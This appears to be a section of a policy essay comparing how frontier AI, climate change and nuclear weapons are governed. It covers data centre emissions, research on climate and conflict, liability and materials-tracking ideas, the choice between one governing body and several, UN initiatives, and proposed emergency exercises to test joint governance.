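
In April 2025 the International Energy Agency estimated that data centres had used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world total, and would use about 945 by 2030. These figures cover all data centres, including those that do no AI work. Generating their electricity emitted about 180 million tonnes of CO2 a year. The agency expected these emissions to reach 300 million tonnes by 2035, or 500 million if AI grew especially fast.

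AI could also cut emissions by helping people run power grids, factories, buildings and lorries more efficiently. The agency estimated that wide use of existing applications could save 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035, but saw no guarantee that companies would adopt them. The share of these savings needed to cancel out the data centres' emissions is

300 million ÷ 1,400 million ≈ 21%

or about 36% if data centres emit 500 million tonnes. Even the higher figure is less than 1% of the world's current greenhouse gas emissions, so AI's direct effect on the climate looks fairly small. It matters much more in a few places. In Ireland, data centres used over a fifth of the country's electricity in 2024.

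Sander (2026), in *Constructing Security for the Twin Transitions*, doubts that digital technology will deliver the promised savings. The Commission presents it as a way to reach its climate goals, but its 2025 plan for AI has only a brief paragraph on the energy and water use of data centres. Sander also notes that AI can speed up oil and gas production, which would offset some of the savings.

The EU's permit market already deals with most of this problem. If a new data centre in Frankfurt makes power stations burn more gas, the cap stays the same, so other companies have to emit less, now or later. No joint authority for AI and climate has to approve the data centre. The United States accounts for about 45% of data centre electricity use and has no national cap, so the extra emissions there add to the total.

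### Climate and war

In 2013 Solomon Hsiang, Marshall Burke and Edward Miguel combined 60 studies and concluded that unusual heat or extreme rainfall substantially raised the risk of conflict between groups. Halvard Buhaug and 25 colleagues objected that the three had mixed very different kinds of violence and chosen results that favoured their conclusion.

Katharine Mach and colleagues then interviewed 11 experts with differing views and published the results in *Nature* in 2019. The experts estimated that climate had influenced between 3% and 20% of the risk of armed conflict within countries over the past century. They considered poverty, weak government and a recent history of violence more important. They estimated a 13% chance that climate change would substantially increase this risk with 2°C of warming, and a 26% chance with 4°C.

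This evidence suggests that climate has a modest effect on civil wars, mostly in poor countries that depend on farming. It supports few conclusions about war between nuclear powers. India suspended its water-sharing treaty with Pakistan in April 2025 because of a militant attack in Kashmir, not a drought. The treaty had survived several wars since 1960. Helping farmers and weak governments cope with bad harvests would therefore do more to prevent climate-related conflict than merging climate talks with nuclear ones.

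### Which lessons transfer

| | Frontier AI | Climate change | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | About ten leading developers, with more catching up | Every country and billions of consumers | Nine states |
| Visibility of the activity | Large data centres are visible, experiments inside them are not | High, since fuel use reveals most emissions | Silos are visible, stored warheads are not |
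| Speed | Months between models, possibly hours in an incident | Decades | Years to build, minutes to launch |
| Cost of restraint | Lost growth and medical advances, and perhaps a lost lead | Investment now, with savings on fuel and damage later | Loss of a deterrent, but lower military spending |
| Who is harmed | Possibly everyone | Poor countries and future generations most | People in target areas, then those who run short of food |
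| Can people reverse a failure? | Not if they lose control for good | Only partly, over centuries | Survivors could rebuild, but the dead would number millions or billions |

Governments can reuse a method from one field in another when the problems are alike in the relevant way. In *Existential threats beyond the bomb*, Seifert, Iftekhar and Duforest (2023) suggest tracking the key materials of other dangerous technologies the way inspectors track uranium. For example, sellers of benchtop machines that print DNA could check buyers' backgrounds. The method works as long as a technology depends on a few scarce products. Seifert and colleagues warn that AI and biotechnology may eventually give small groups destructive powers that once required a state's heavy industry.

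Seifert and colleagues also want developers to be legally liable for the harm their products cause. Civil nuclear power offers a model. Many countries require the operator of a nuclear power station to carry insurance and to pay for accidents even when it is not at fault. But a company worth €100 billion that caused €1 trillion of damage could pay at most a tenth of it. Liability therefore deters moderate accidents better than global ones, and nobody could enforce it after an extinction.

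Permit trading is used in climate policy but would work poorly for AI. One factory can pay another to cut emissions in its place, but a developer cannot make a dangerous model safer by paying a competitor to test a different model.

### One body or several

Negotiating over several risks together can make new bargains possible. Suppose a climate deal would bring Country A a gain of 3 and Country B a loss of 2, while an AI deal would do the reverse. Either deal alone would fail because one country would lose, but the two together would leave each country better off by 1. The EU struck a bargain of this kind in 2004. It backed Russia's bid to join the World Trade Organization, and Russia soon ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which could not take effect without it.

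Joint negotiations can also let a dispute over one issue disrupt talks on the others. China suspended climate talks with the United States in August 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. If three agreements each have an independent 50% chance of success and governments negotiate them separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5%. That chance falls to 12.5% if all three have to pass together.

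The same trade-off exists within AI governance. In 2020 Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp argued that a central body would have more political influence and would stop countries from choosing the forum with the weakest rules. It would also spare small states the cost of attending many meetings. But it would be slow to set up, and a badly designed one would be hard to replace. Military AI shows the drawback of having several forums. Garcia finds that some uses fall under more than one set of principles and others under none.

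Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, call for a system centred on the UN because AI crosses borders and national rules cannot contain it. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, reviews a 2025 book in which Maas sees more promise in overlapping institutions that can experiment and learn from one another. Chesterman, who worked for the UN's advisory body on AI, thinks this is too hopeful. When the UN examined the seven main international AI initiatives in 2024, only the G7 members had joined all of them, and about 100 countries had joined none.

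Chesterman's main objection applies to either design. A few companies decide what AI to build and when to release it, and an institution without power over them can only make requests. Governments have such power, for instance through export controls on chips, but they use it for other purposes. Chesterman also argues that it usually takes a crisis to create a major institution, as it took the Second World War to create the UN. Even then it can take years, as with the IAEA, which opened 12 years after Hiroshima.

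Recent votes suggest that governments agree more easily on shared science than on a shared political forum. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly approved the members of its scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to two, although the United States called the panel an overreach (WTOP News, *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*, 2026). In November a committee voted by only 79 to 57 to affirm the UN's role in discussions of civilian AI, and both the United States and the EU objected (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026).

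### Bodies that already cover several risks

The Security Council is the only world body that could issue binding orders on all three risks, but any of its five permanent members can veto them. In December 2021 Russia vetoed a resolution, supported by 12 of the 15 members, that would have made climate change a regular part of the Council's work on preventing conflict.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a more flexible arrangement, an "emergency platform" that would bring governments, UN agencies, companies and others together after a "complex global shock". Such a shock seriously disrupts many countries and several parts of life at once, as a pandemic or a collapse of the internet might. He wanted standing authority to convene the platform automatically. When governments adopted the Pact for the Future in September 2024, they asked the Secretary-General only to consider ways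 to strengthen the UN's response within existing powers and in consultation with them. The Secretary-General can call a meeting and coordinate UN agencies, but cannot order a country to share food or shut down a data centre.

The Pact has had more concrete results for AI alone. Its annex on digital technology, the Global Digital Compact, led to the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue.

### Testing whether joint governance helps

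An emergency exercise could test fairly cheaply whether a joint body would help. Officials would face a heatwave, a power cut and a missile warning on the same day, without knowing that AI agents had corrupted the warning data. Some teams would work through their usual ministries, while others would have nuclear, energy and AI specialists in one room. If the mixed teams discovered the corrupted data sooner across many such exercises, governments would have good reason to create a permanent joint body.

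The joint risk assessment that the Commission planned for 2026 could also test whether assessing the risks together changes decisions. Each department could record its spending plans before reading the assessment and explain any later changes. The joint work would have been useful if, for example, it led the energy department to pay for backup power at a missile-warning centre that nobody had thought to protect. If every budget stayed the same, the Commission would have little reason to build a larger joint system.
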